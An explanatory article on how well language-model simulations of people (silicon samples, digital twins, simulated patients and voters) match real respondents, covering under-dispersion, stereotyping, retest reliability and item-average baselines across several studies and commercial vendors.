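# How faithfully language models simulate ordinary people's limited knowledge and inconsistency

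## Simulated people and how they are checked against real ones

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Much of that text consists of people giving opinions, complaining and answering questions, so a model can produce what a person fitting a given description might write, such as a retired teacher's view of a tax rise or a customer's message about a lost parcel. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have used this ability to replace human participants in studies and tests.

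Researchers and developers use language models to simulate people in three roles. A *simulated respondent* answers survey or experiment questions as if it were a person described to it. Researchers call a large group of these a *silicon sample*. A drugstore chain, for example, can ask ten thousand simulated respondents why they stopped taking a medicine. A *user simulator* plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant or agent (a model that acts through software, for instance by changing a booking). To test an airline's agent, a developer has a second model play a traveller who needs a later flight, has lost the booking number and refuses to pay a fee. A *simulated rater* supplies the preference judgements, labels or grades that a person would otherwise give. For example, it reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer uses thousands of these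 choices to train or score another model.

User simulators and simulated raters are used mostly by AI developers and the researchers who study their models. Simulated respondents have a wider range of users and their own market.

### Who uses simulated respondents

The practice in its present form began with two papers. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues (2023) introduced the silicon sample. They gave a model the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with those the participants had given. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated whole groups of participants in four classic experiments, including Milgram's study of obedience. They reproduced the known findings in three of the experiments, but in the fourth some models were more accurate than people are.

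Companies now sell this method, including Simile, a Palo Alto start-up that grew out of research at Stanford University. *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people in 2025 to learn how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and later added data from the polling company Gallup and other partners. It charges partly by the number of simulated people a client wants. Deloitte is also a client, and Simile's website names the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026. Its head of product says its answers are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population, but that range is hard to interpret without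 knowing how accuracy was measured.

Aaru, one of several competitors, assembles thousands of agents into statistically representative populations, giving each agent traits such as age, income and postcode. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, lists EY, Accenture and McDonald's among its clients and investors and reports a headline valuation of $1 billion, on yearly revenue below $10 million. She also reports the company's favourite evidence, which concerns an EY survey of 3,600 people in 30 countries. In that survey, 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's co-founder says that only 20% to 30% actually do, and that roughly 40% of Aaru's simulated respondents said they would when given the same survey.

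The simulated figure of 40% in that story can be judged in two ways. It predicts what heirs do better than the 82% from the human survey, but it misses the survey result itself by 42 points. Most academic research uses the second test, comparing simulated answers with human answers even when the human answers reflect wishful thinking.

The sellers have a mixed record on forecasting. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls in 14 races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while the polling averages missed it by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses more heavily). Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result. Political campaigns are trying the method anyway. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas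 (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

Some pollsters have declined to use simulated respondents. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that the American polling organisation does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew has tested the method, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the simulated public estimated national opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

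### From a persona prompt to an answer

A simulation starts with a *persona prompt*, the text describing the person the model should play. It may give a few demographic facts or a whole life story. A short one might read: "You are a 52-year-old married woman in Ohio. You work in a pharmacy and usually vote Republican." The survey question comes next, such as "On a scale from 1 to 7, how much do you trust the news media?"

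The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "3" a probability of 40%, "2" 25%, "4" 20%, "1" 10% and "5" 5%, a hundred runs of the same prompt should produce about forty 3s and twenty-five 2s.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them before rescaling, so the 3 in the example rises from 40% to 58% and the 5 falls from 5% to about 1%. At 2 the 3 falls to 30% and the 5 rises to 11%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable answer approaches 100%. A higher temperature therefore makes one simulated woman from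 Ohio less predictable when someone asks her again, but simulating people with different lives and views requires different persona prompts.

Some set-ups ask the model for a reply in its own words instead of a number. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe one such method from PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. Software measures how close the reply is in meaning to a reference statement for each point on the rating scale, then converts those measurements into a distribution of ratings.

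The simulation also depends on whether researchers use a *base model* or an *instruction-tuned model*. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A researcher writes the persona as the opening of a document, such as an interview transcript, and the model continues it. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, as commercial chatbots are. The extra training makes models easier to use and also changes how they imitate people.

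A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent whose persona prompt comes from one real person's earlier answers, and which researchers compare with that same person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of twins so far. Each twin's prompt held one American's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text, covering demographics, personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. The team then gave 19 new studies to both the people and their twins and compared their answers on 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

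### Four levels of fidelity

A simulation can succeed or fail at four levels: the average answer, the spread of answers, the way one person's answers relate to each other, and the match with a particular individual. It can do well at one level and badly at another, as an invented example shows. Five people rate how much they agree, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), that the government should reduce income differences and that it should raise taxes on high earners. A model then simulates each person.

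| | Income differences, real | Income differences, simulated | Taxes, real | Taxes, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Ewa | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The averages are perfect. A newspaper that printed only the mean would print the right number for both questions.

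The simulated answers show *under-dispersion*, meaning that they vary less from person to person than real people's answers do. The *standard deviation* measures how far answers typically lie from their average. On income differences, the real answers lie −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their average of 4. The squares of those distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9. The average of the squares (the *variance*) is 4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2. The same steps give 0.9 for the simulated answers.

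The link between the two questions is wrong as well. *Correlation* expresses how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise and fall in exact step):

$$r = \frac{\text{average of } (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{s_x \, s_y}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the two standard deviations. Among the real people, the products average 2.4, so the correlation is 2.4 / (2 × 2) = 0.6. People who want smaller income differences tend to want higher taxes on the rich, but Ben supports the taxes less than he supports the goal, and Dev supports them more. Among the simulated people, the correlation is exactly 1. Political scientists call the extent to which a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another *constraint*, and the simulation has too much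 of it compared with the real people.

Finally, the simulated people do not match the individuals they are based on. Ana opposes redistribution more firmly than anyone else in the group, but her simulated version mildly favours it. Across the five people, the correlation between real and simulated answers is 0 on both questions.

Real simulations, like the constructed example, do well at one level and badly at another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varied four ordinary choices (the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt format and the demographic details in the prompt) and scored each combination on how well it ranked participants, reproduced the distribution of answers and recovered the correlation between two psychological scales. Combinations that did well on one score generally did not do well on the others. The paper also reran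 one of the original studies in *Out of One, Many*. Depending on the set-up, the correlation between the pattern of links among variables in the silicon sample and the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and still found meaningful divergence from human samples.

The choice of measure can hide a simulation's failure. Peng and colleagues score accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between person and twin as a fraction of the scale's length. In the example above, the average gap is 1.6 points on a scale 6 points long, so the simulation scores 0.73 although it contains no information about who thinks what. The study's full twins scored 0.748. Completely random answers scored 0.629, a model with no personal information 0.734, and a model with only 14 demographic facts 0.746. The hundreds of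 extra answers given to the full twins therefore barely raised accuracy. Correlation across people separates the versions better, though it is weak even for the full twins, at 0.20. It was 0.15 with demographics only, 0.08 with no personal information and 0.00 for random answers.

It also matters whether a correlation is calculated across questions or across people. An earlier study of simulated twins, which used two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers with their twin's across questions. A simulator can do well on that measure by learning which things nearly everyone rates high or low. Testing whether it can tell one person from another requires correlating real and simulated answers to the same question across people.

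### Human baselines and retest reliability

A perfect simulator would match the *human baseline*, which is the score one group of real people gets when compared with another. A simulator should not have to score 1, because even groups of real people drawn from the same public differ by chance. Two polls of 1,000 people each, for example, will typically differ by about two percentage points on an evenly divided question.

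A simulation can be unfaithful because its answers are more typical than real people's. Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, built a simulated respondent from each one's attributes, and used the human data to estimate the expected answer for someone with that profile. The real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the expected answers, compared with 0.59 for simulated answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for those from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26, respectively, with the answers of the actual people behind the profiles.

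For a match with one individual, the natural baseline is that individual on another day. People who answer 5 in March may answer 4 in April without having changed their minds about anything. Test theory writes an observed answer as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the person's steady position and $E$ is the passing noise of mood, attention or a misread word. *Retest reliability*, how closely the answers agree when the same people are asked the same question twice, is then the variance between people's steady positions divided by the total variance:

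$$\text{retest reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The real answers in the example had a variance of 4. If 3 of that comes from lasting differences between people and 1 from noise, the reliability is 3/4, or 0.75. This is also the expected correlation between the March and April answers, because they share only the lasting differences. A simulator that reproduced each person perfectly, including the amount of noise in their answers, would correlate 0.75 with the real answers. One that gave each person's steady position without the noise would correlate 0.87, the square root of 0.75, which is the highest correlation a simulator can be expected to reach.

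The formula assumes that nobody's real opinion changes between the two askings and that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. Neither assumption holds exactly, because some people change their minds and others remember their first answer and repeat it. Many surveys also ask each question only once, which leaves reliability unknown. Suchecki and Florès dealt with this by trying values for human reliability from 1.0 down to 0.5. At every value, profiles predicted the models' answers better than they predicted people's.

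Researchers often divide a simulator's score by the human retest score and report the ratio. The Colgate-Palmolive method reproduced people's ranking of products at about 90% of human retest reliability across 57 product surveys. For digital twins, Peng and colleagues cite two earlier ratios, 85% for the interview-based twins and 88% for an early test of the twins they later used. In that early test, the twins' raw accuracy was 72%, so the human retest score must have been about 82%. The accuracy measure gives even random answers a fairly high score, which also raises the ratio. If random answers did as well on those questions as they did in the later study, their ratio would be about 77%.

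### Too knowledgeable, too consistent, too alike

Critics bring three charges against simulated people, and each needs its own evidence.

Simulated people are criticized as too knowledgeable when their answers draw on more knowledge than the people they represent would have. For example, a simulated school-leaver knows too much if it gets 19 of 20 questions about government right and real school-leavers average 11. *Knowledge leakage* is the effect on a simulated answer of facts the described person could not know. It can be harder to see, because it can occur even when the simulated person claims not to know those facts.

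A simulated person's answers can be too consistent in two ways. The person may repeat an answer over time where a real one would waver, or may hold opinions on different issues that fit together more neatly than real opinions do, which is excess constraint. A model can have either problem without the other.

The complaint that simulated people are too alike is about differences between people, and its usual sign is under-dispersion. This is easy to confuse with consistency over time, but the reliability formula shows why the two need separate measures. Imagined figures illustrate the problem: in a simulation where lasting differences between people and noise each have a variance of 0.2, each person's answers vary far less over time than a real person's, whose noise variance was 1 in the earlier example. Yet retest reliability is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, well below the human 0.75, because the simulated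 people differ so little that even a small amount of noise changes their ranking. Someone who looked only at reliability would therefore call the simulation erratic, even though anyone who watched one simulated person answer twice would find that person rigid.

Simulated people can also be too alike within a group while the groups differ too much from each other. If a model had every Democratic persona answer 7 and every Republican persona answer 1, the overall spread could be wider than among real people, even though no two Democrats differed. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports some evidence of this from Pew's experiment, in which simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and were nearly unanimous on some questions.

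Simulated people can know too much without being alike or consistent. Five of them could all pass a civics exam that most of the public would fail, and still disagree about taxes, contradict themselves and give different answers next month.

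## Differences between people

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do. Researchers often express this under-dispersion as a ratio. If real answers to a question have a standard deviation of 2 points and simulated answers have one of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers to political surveys varied less than real ones and changed with the wording of the prompt. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that models which replace human participants misportray identity groups and understate the variety within them.

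Researchers have since given models far more information about each person and used much stronger models. Both changes have helped in some respects, but simulated people still resemble each other too much.

### Spread, chance and stereotype

The variance of simulated answers, like that of human answers, comes from lasting differences and from noise. In a simulation, the lasting differences are between persona prompts, and the noise comes from randomly sampling each answer. Only the differences between persona prompts represent differences between people.

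A developer can therefore correct the total spread without improving the simulation. Suppose the real answers have a standard deviation of 2, the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance (the top of the correlation formula) is 0.4. The correlation between real and simulated answers is then 0.4 / (2 × 1) = 0.20. The developer then raises the temperature until the simulated standard deviation is also 2. If the added variation is random and unrelated to people's opinions, the covariance stays at 0.4 and the correlation falls to 0.4 / (2 × 2) = 0.10. The simulation is then half as good at telling people apart, even though its standard deviation matches that of the real answers.

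Stereotyping is a separate fault, in which groups differ too much and their members too little. For example, two equally large parties might average 3 and 5 on a seven-point question, with a variance of 3 within each party. Each party's average is 1 point from the overall average of 4, which adds 1 to the variance, so party membership accounts for a quarter of the total variance of 4. A simulation might put the party averages at 2.5 and 5.5, with a variance of only 0.25 within each party. The total variance would then be 2.5, with party accounting for 90% of it, so the simulated public would be too uniform overall even though its parties are too far apart.

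### Nineteen studies of digital twins

The digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues is the most thorough test of whether detailed personal information solves these problems. Its 23 authors designed the 19 studies in their own fields, including news, privacy, luxury goods and job choice, and preregistered all 164 outcomes. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 Americans took part, many in several studies, for a combined sample of 13,506. Acting as each participant's digital twin, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then filled in the same questionnaires. Much of the material was new, which made it less likely that the results were in the model's training data.

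The full twins were slightly more accurate than personas with only 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Almost nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond, rather than from information about the individual.

The twins' correlation with their real counterparts averaged about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the weak correlation between height and intelligence. Still, the relationship was fairly consistent, with 157 of the 164 correlations positive and 97 statistically significant under a strict test.

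Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In the paper's example, two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 while the other answers 4. Their demographics-only twins might both answer 3, so each is one point off. Their full-persona twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. The example comes from a real outcome in the study, for which full personas raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A company could use such twins to guess which of its customers feel least in control, but it could not rely on them to estimate how many would answer 2.

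The twins' answers varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant in 140 of those. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's answer, by 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal information, and by 0.132 from the answer of a persona based only on demographics. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, because the twins resembled their demographic profiles more than the people they were meant to simulate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, since real answers contain passing noise that no simulator can predict, which widens the gap to the person however much information the twin has. But this noise cannot explain why the twins' answers varied less than people's.

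The twins also missed group averages. On a typical outcome, their average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error a researcher would expect from surveying only ten real people. Some of the errors were systematic. The twins expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts did, and they scored higher on questions with a correct answer.

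The team calculated how accurate each participant's twin was over all outcomes and trained a statistical model to predict that accuracy from demographic facts. Twins were least accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, for people at either end of the political scale, and for people whose attendance at religious services was unusually high or low. Under-dispersion probably explains part of this, because a simulator that stays near the middle of the scale will make larger errors for people with strong views than for moderates.

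Changing the set-up did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' earlier answers. The original GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero did best, with a correlation of 0.232. Its gain over the usual setting fits the arithmetic above, because a temperature of zero removes most of the randomness from the twins' answers. A summary worked about as well as the full persona, which was ten times as long.

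The background questions may set a low limit on how well any method can predict people's answers. To test this, the team gave the same background answers to XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, and trained it for each outcome on real participants' answers to that outcome. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, its predictions for other people had an average correlation below 0.29 with their real answers. The twins were given no one's answers to the new questions, yet their correlations equalled those of XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. This is the study's most encouraging result, because a researcher who wants a rough ranking on a new question would otherwise have to survey about 180 people first.

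### Two more favourable results

The participants and their twins came from an earlier project with more favorable results. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for about two and a half hours per person. The fourth wave repeated 88 questions from the earlier ones to measure how consistently people answer. The team left those questions out of the twins' prompts and then asked the twins to answer them. The paper's headline figure of 88% is the twins' accuracy (71.7%) divided by the people's own retest accuracy (81.7%).

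That ratio looks less impressive given that random answers scored 59.2% on these questions, which is 72% of the retest score. *Twin-2K-500* did not compare the full twins with personas built only from demographics, so it could not show how much the 500 answers contributed.

Some of the study's individual results are more informative than the average. Participants chose whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. In a choice between two lotteries, the people were split, but every twin took the safer one.

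In the other favourable study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their debts. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and played several economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports the well-known result from the paper's first version, that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers on the retest.

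Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their paper now leads with plain accuracy, the share of 150 survey questions on which the simulation gave exactly the same answer as the person.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
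| A short paragraph that the person wrote | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation scores 72.8%, which is 92% of people's own retest score of 79.5%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3%, or 75% of the retest score, so most of the simulation's 92% comes from knowing what people in general answer. Knowing the individual adds 13.5 points, two thirds of the 20.2-point gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. That is a much better result than the Columbia twins achieved.

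Park and colleagues calculate their main correlations across questions, so a simulator can score well by predicting what is typical of people in general. Their personality test gives each participant five scores, and most people score higher on some traits than on others. In the *Twin-2K-500* sample, for example, agreeableness averaged 4.0 out of 5 and neuroticism 2.7. Park and colleagues' demographic simulation reached a correlation of 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample's average scores for every participant. With the interview and survey answers together, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test themselves.

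Differences in scoring do not explain the whole gap between the two teams. Park and colleagues repeated the Columbia team's test of whether a simulation is closer to the person it simulates or to a generic simulation with no personal information. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the simulation agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The spread of answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread. For questions with ordered answers, the study also reports a polychoric correlation, which treats each rating as a rough reading of a continuous opinion. Researchers normally calculate this correlation across people, one question at a time. It was 0.64 for the best simulation and 0.76 for people's own retest.

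The most likely reason is that Park and colleagues' questions were more closely related to the information in the prompts. The interview covered politics, religion, work and family, as the General Social Survey does. The team removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, but people volunteer information beyond what the interviewer asks for. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the transcripts of 200 participants as stating the answer to 10.5% of the remaining questions, and as stating or implying it for 41%. For example, one participant had been on disability benefits for 17 years, which in effect answered a question about having a supervisor at work. The extra information did not improve predictions on the economic games, for which the transcripts contained almost no clues.

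The richer prompts also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, except for religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Accuracy for the best- and worst-predicted levels of education differed by 6.9 points with demographic facts and by 2.7 with the interview and survey answers. People's own retest scores differed by 3.5 points across the same groups, so some people are harder to predict partly because they answer less consistently. The Columbia team had no retest for its 19 new studies, so it could not separate the effect of inconsistent answers from a bias in the model.

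Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, which sells simulated people, and a fourth holds equity in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, and revised the paper afterward.

### The average answer to each question

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They split a person's answer to a question into four parts:

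$$x_{pi} = \bar{x}_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average human answer to question $i$, $a_p$ is person $p$'s tendency to answer higher or lower than others on everything, $b_{pi}$ is that person's lasting view on this question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that changes from day to day. Suppose people rate jazz 4 out of 7 on average. Carla rates most things half a point higher than others do, likes jazz 2 points more than that habit would suggest, and is in a mood that lowers her answer by half a point. She answers 4 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.

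A simulator that gives the average answer for everyone is often close to each person's answer, but it contains no information about how individuals differ. Ahn and colleagues used this approach as a baseline, predicting each participant's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. They compared this baseline with published simulations in four sets of data. They also measured how much of people's deviations from the average the simulations explained, and how widely the simulated answers varied.

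| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the question's average | Personal deviations explained | Simulated spread as a share of human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Columbia team's new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| 40 social science experiments, a Qwen model trained on 170 others | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |
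| Survey on the 2016 American election, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |

The average answer to each question predicted people's responses more accurately than the model every time. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the *Twin-2K-500* test, the model reached 89% of people's retest accuracy, and the average reached 93%. This comparison explains the high accuracy figures, but the average isn't a practical substitute for a simulator, because calculating it requires real people's answers to the questions a simulator is supposed to spare researchers from asking.

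The repeated questions in *Twin-2K-500* also show how much a simulator could have learned. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the average, general tendencies to answer high or low made up 6.4%, and lasting views on particular questions made up 54.8%. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific views, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Most of the variation the simulations miss therefore comes from stable differences between people, not noise.

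Richer personas helped a little. In the Columbia data, the language model explained 0.1% of personal deviations with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full persona. The simulated answers did reflect individual participants, because the explained share almost vanished when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's simulated answers to somebody else. But the language model explained less than the personas allow, since a simple statistical model trained on the same background answers, and on other people's answers to each question, explained 9.0%.

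The gains were mostly on questions related to the persona's contents. On ten *Twin-2K-500* questions about support for public policies, the model recovered question-specific views amounting to 13.4% of the variance in people's deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, the figure was 0.4%, although people's views there were nearly as stable. A persona that lists someone's party and ideology helps a model predict their position on taxes but is of very little use for predicting their taste in jazz. The same pattern would explain why two-hour interviews helped so much with Park and colleagues' survey questions but not with their economic games.

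Further training can make simulated people differ from each other about as much as real people do, yet leave the model worse at predicting which person holds which view. After the Columbia team trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, it produced 93% of the human spread in the new studies, up from 63%, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Park and colleagues had more success with this method, reaching 75.2% accuracy with a Qwen model, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the exact questions they wanted to predict. The social science experiments in the table suggest that this overlap accounts for the better result. One version of the trained model there explained 7.6% of personal deviations in the studies it had trained on and 0.7% in studies it had not seen.

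Few researchers would have noticed this kind of problem. Ahn and colleagues found 52 published studies that used simulated answers. Of these, 35 checked only whether the average answer to each question was right, and only six compared the simulated answers with individual participants' answers across several questions.

### People with the same description

Many simulations have no interview or earlier survey to draw on, so they describe each person in a line or a paragraph. Descriptions this short can distinguish only a limited number of people.

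Clinics use simulated patients to train counsellors, and developers use them to test AI therapists. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents on eight questionnaires about symptoms. One of them, the PHQ-9, lists nine symptoms of depression and asks people to rate each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Someone who rates six symptoms 3 and the other three 0 gets the same total, 18, as someone who rates all nine 2. The study therefore compared simulated patients only with real people who had the same total, so that differences in overall severity could not affect the result.

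Simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score, depending on the model and the questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, at totals from 15 to 24, every model reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of its responses, whereas only about half of comparable real respondents did. The models behaved as if each question had one typical answer for a given severity. For example, a simulated patient whose prompt says "moderate" answers mostly with 2s, reporting similar trouble with sleep, appetite and concentration.

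The paper uses information theory to explain the lack of variety. A prompt that names one of four severities carries at most two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Any further difference between simulated patients has to come from randomness in the models' answers, and there was little of it. When the researchers added enough random noise to match human variation, the pattern of which symptoms occurred together lost most of its resemblance to the pattern in real patients.

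People who imitate patients do not give such regular answers. One of the study's data sets included 39 students who were told to feign an injury for money. At the same total score, they answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as students with genuine injuries. For models playing a genuinely injured student, the figure was never above 0.37. The human groups are small, but the difference is large.

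This uniformity affects any use of the simulated patients. An AI agent that assesses depression has to notice which symptoms a patient lacks, and these patients lacked almost none. The agent in the study also placed only a quarter of them in the severity band stated in their prompts. That share rose to about half when each patient was given a real person's symptom profile. Real profiles were also the most effective way to restore variety. When the model's only task was to put such a profile into words, the interviews regained half to two thirds of the missing variation.

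Ordinary survey personas also answer more alike than real people do. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave questions from two South Korean surveys to 640 Korean personas, each with a written life story. There were four personas for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Asked for their first and second choices among five to nine policy options, two GPT-6 Sol personas from the same combination picked an identical pair 46 to 47% of the time. Two real respondents who shared these traits did so 4 to 8% of the time. The researchers ran the survey at a temperature of zero, which removes chance from each answer and probably raises the personas' figure somewhat, but the different life stories still made little difference. When offered only two options, every persona preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave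 benefits, as did 61% of the Korean public.

The life stories did not bring the personas closer to public opinion either. With no persona, the model's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 41 percentage points. Adding four demographic facts reduced the difference to 30 points, and with the full life story added as well, it was 31.

In this study, the personas often reversed real differences between groups rather than exaggerating them. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. They also reversed more differences than they matched when the human gap exceeded 5 points, so small and uncertain human differences do not explain the result.

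European evidence is more favourable. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 got the direction of group differences right 83% and 81% of the time after seeing a few examples, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. Jang and colleagues also had better results with another survey, on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. Their personas included each real respondent's political party, and most models could tell which of two groups was more supportive when the real gap exceeded 5 points. They still misjudged the level of support by 10 to 32 points. Models seem to handle group differences best when the description includes a trait, such as party, that people often mention when they write about the issue.

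Letting simulated people talk to each other does not make them more varied. Jang and colleagues had groups of six personas debate a policy for three rounds. On six of seven questions, the groups finished with a similar balance of opinion whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. In most models, the results were nearly the same when the personas could not read each other's contributions. The model's own leaning largely determined the final balance. On whether to stop building nuclear reactors, all six models finished with a majority for stopping, whereas the real citizens' panel had finished with 59% for continuing.

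### Newer models

Stronger models have made simulated people more accurate but not reliably more varied. On Jang and colleagues' original questionnaire, personas from the older GPT-4.1-mini picked identical pairs 51 to 93% of the time. GPT-6 Sol gave more varied answers but was still far from the human figure. Larger models and explicit reasoning reduced the uniformity of simulated patients without removing it. In the Columbia data, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of people's personal deviations than GPT-4.1 did.

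In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the oldest model, GPT-3, had the widest spread of answers, at 0.99 of the human figure, though this was measured on only a few political questions. GPT-3 was a base model, and training its successors as assistants may have narrowed their answers. Park and colleagues found a similar reversal, with the more accurate of two commercial models having less spread. Given demographic prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more of people's survey answers than GPT-4o, but its answers had only 70% of the human spread, while GPT-4o's had nearly all of it.

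## Limited knowledge and ability

Human ignorance is hard to simulate, partly because people get questions wrong for different reasons.

Suppose a quiz asks what 100 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit. A person can get the answer, 212, by remembering the boiling point of water or by multiplying 100 by 1.8 and adding 32.

Someone who knows neither the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit nor the formula for converting from Celsius lacks a fact. They should say "don't know" or guess, and the guesses of a thousand people like them should vary widely. Someone who knows the formula but is bad at mental arithmetic lacks an ability. They will usually convert 10 degrees correctly, because 18 + 32 is easy, but will often slip on 37 degrees. A good simulation of them therefore makes more mistakes as the sums get harder. A calculator would help them, but not the person who lacks the fact. Someone who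 thinks the exact rule is "double it and add 30" has a false belief, which a calculator would not correct. They will confidently give 230 as the boiling point today and again next month, although their rule gives the right answer, 50, for 10 degrees.

An instruction to get some questions wrong doesn't specify which questions a model should miss, what wrong answers it should give or whether it should repeat those answers when asked again.

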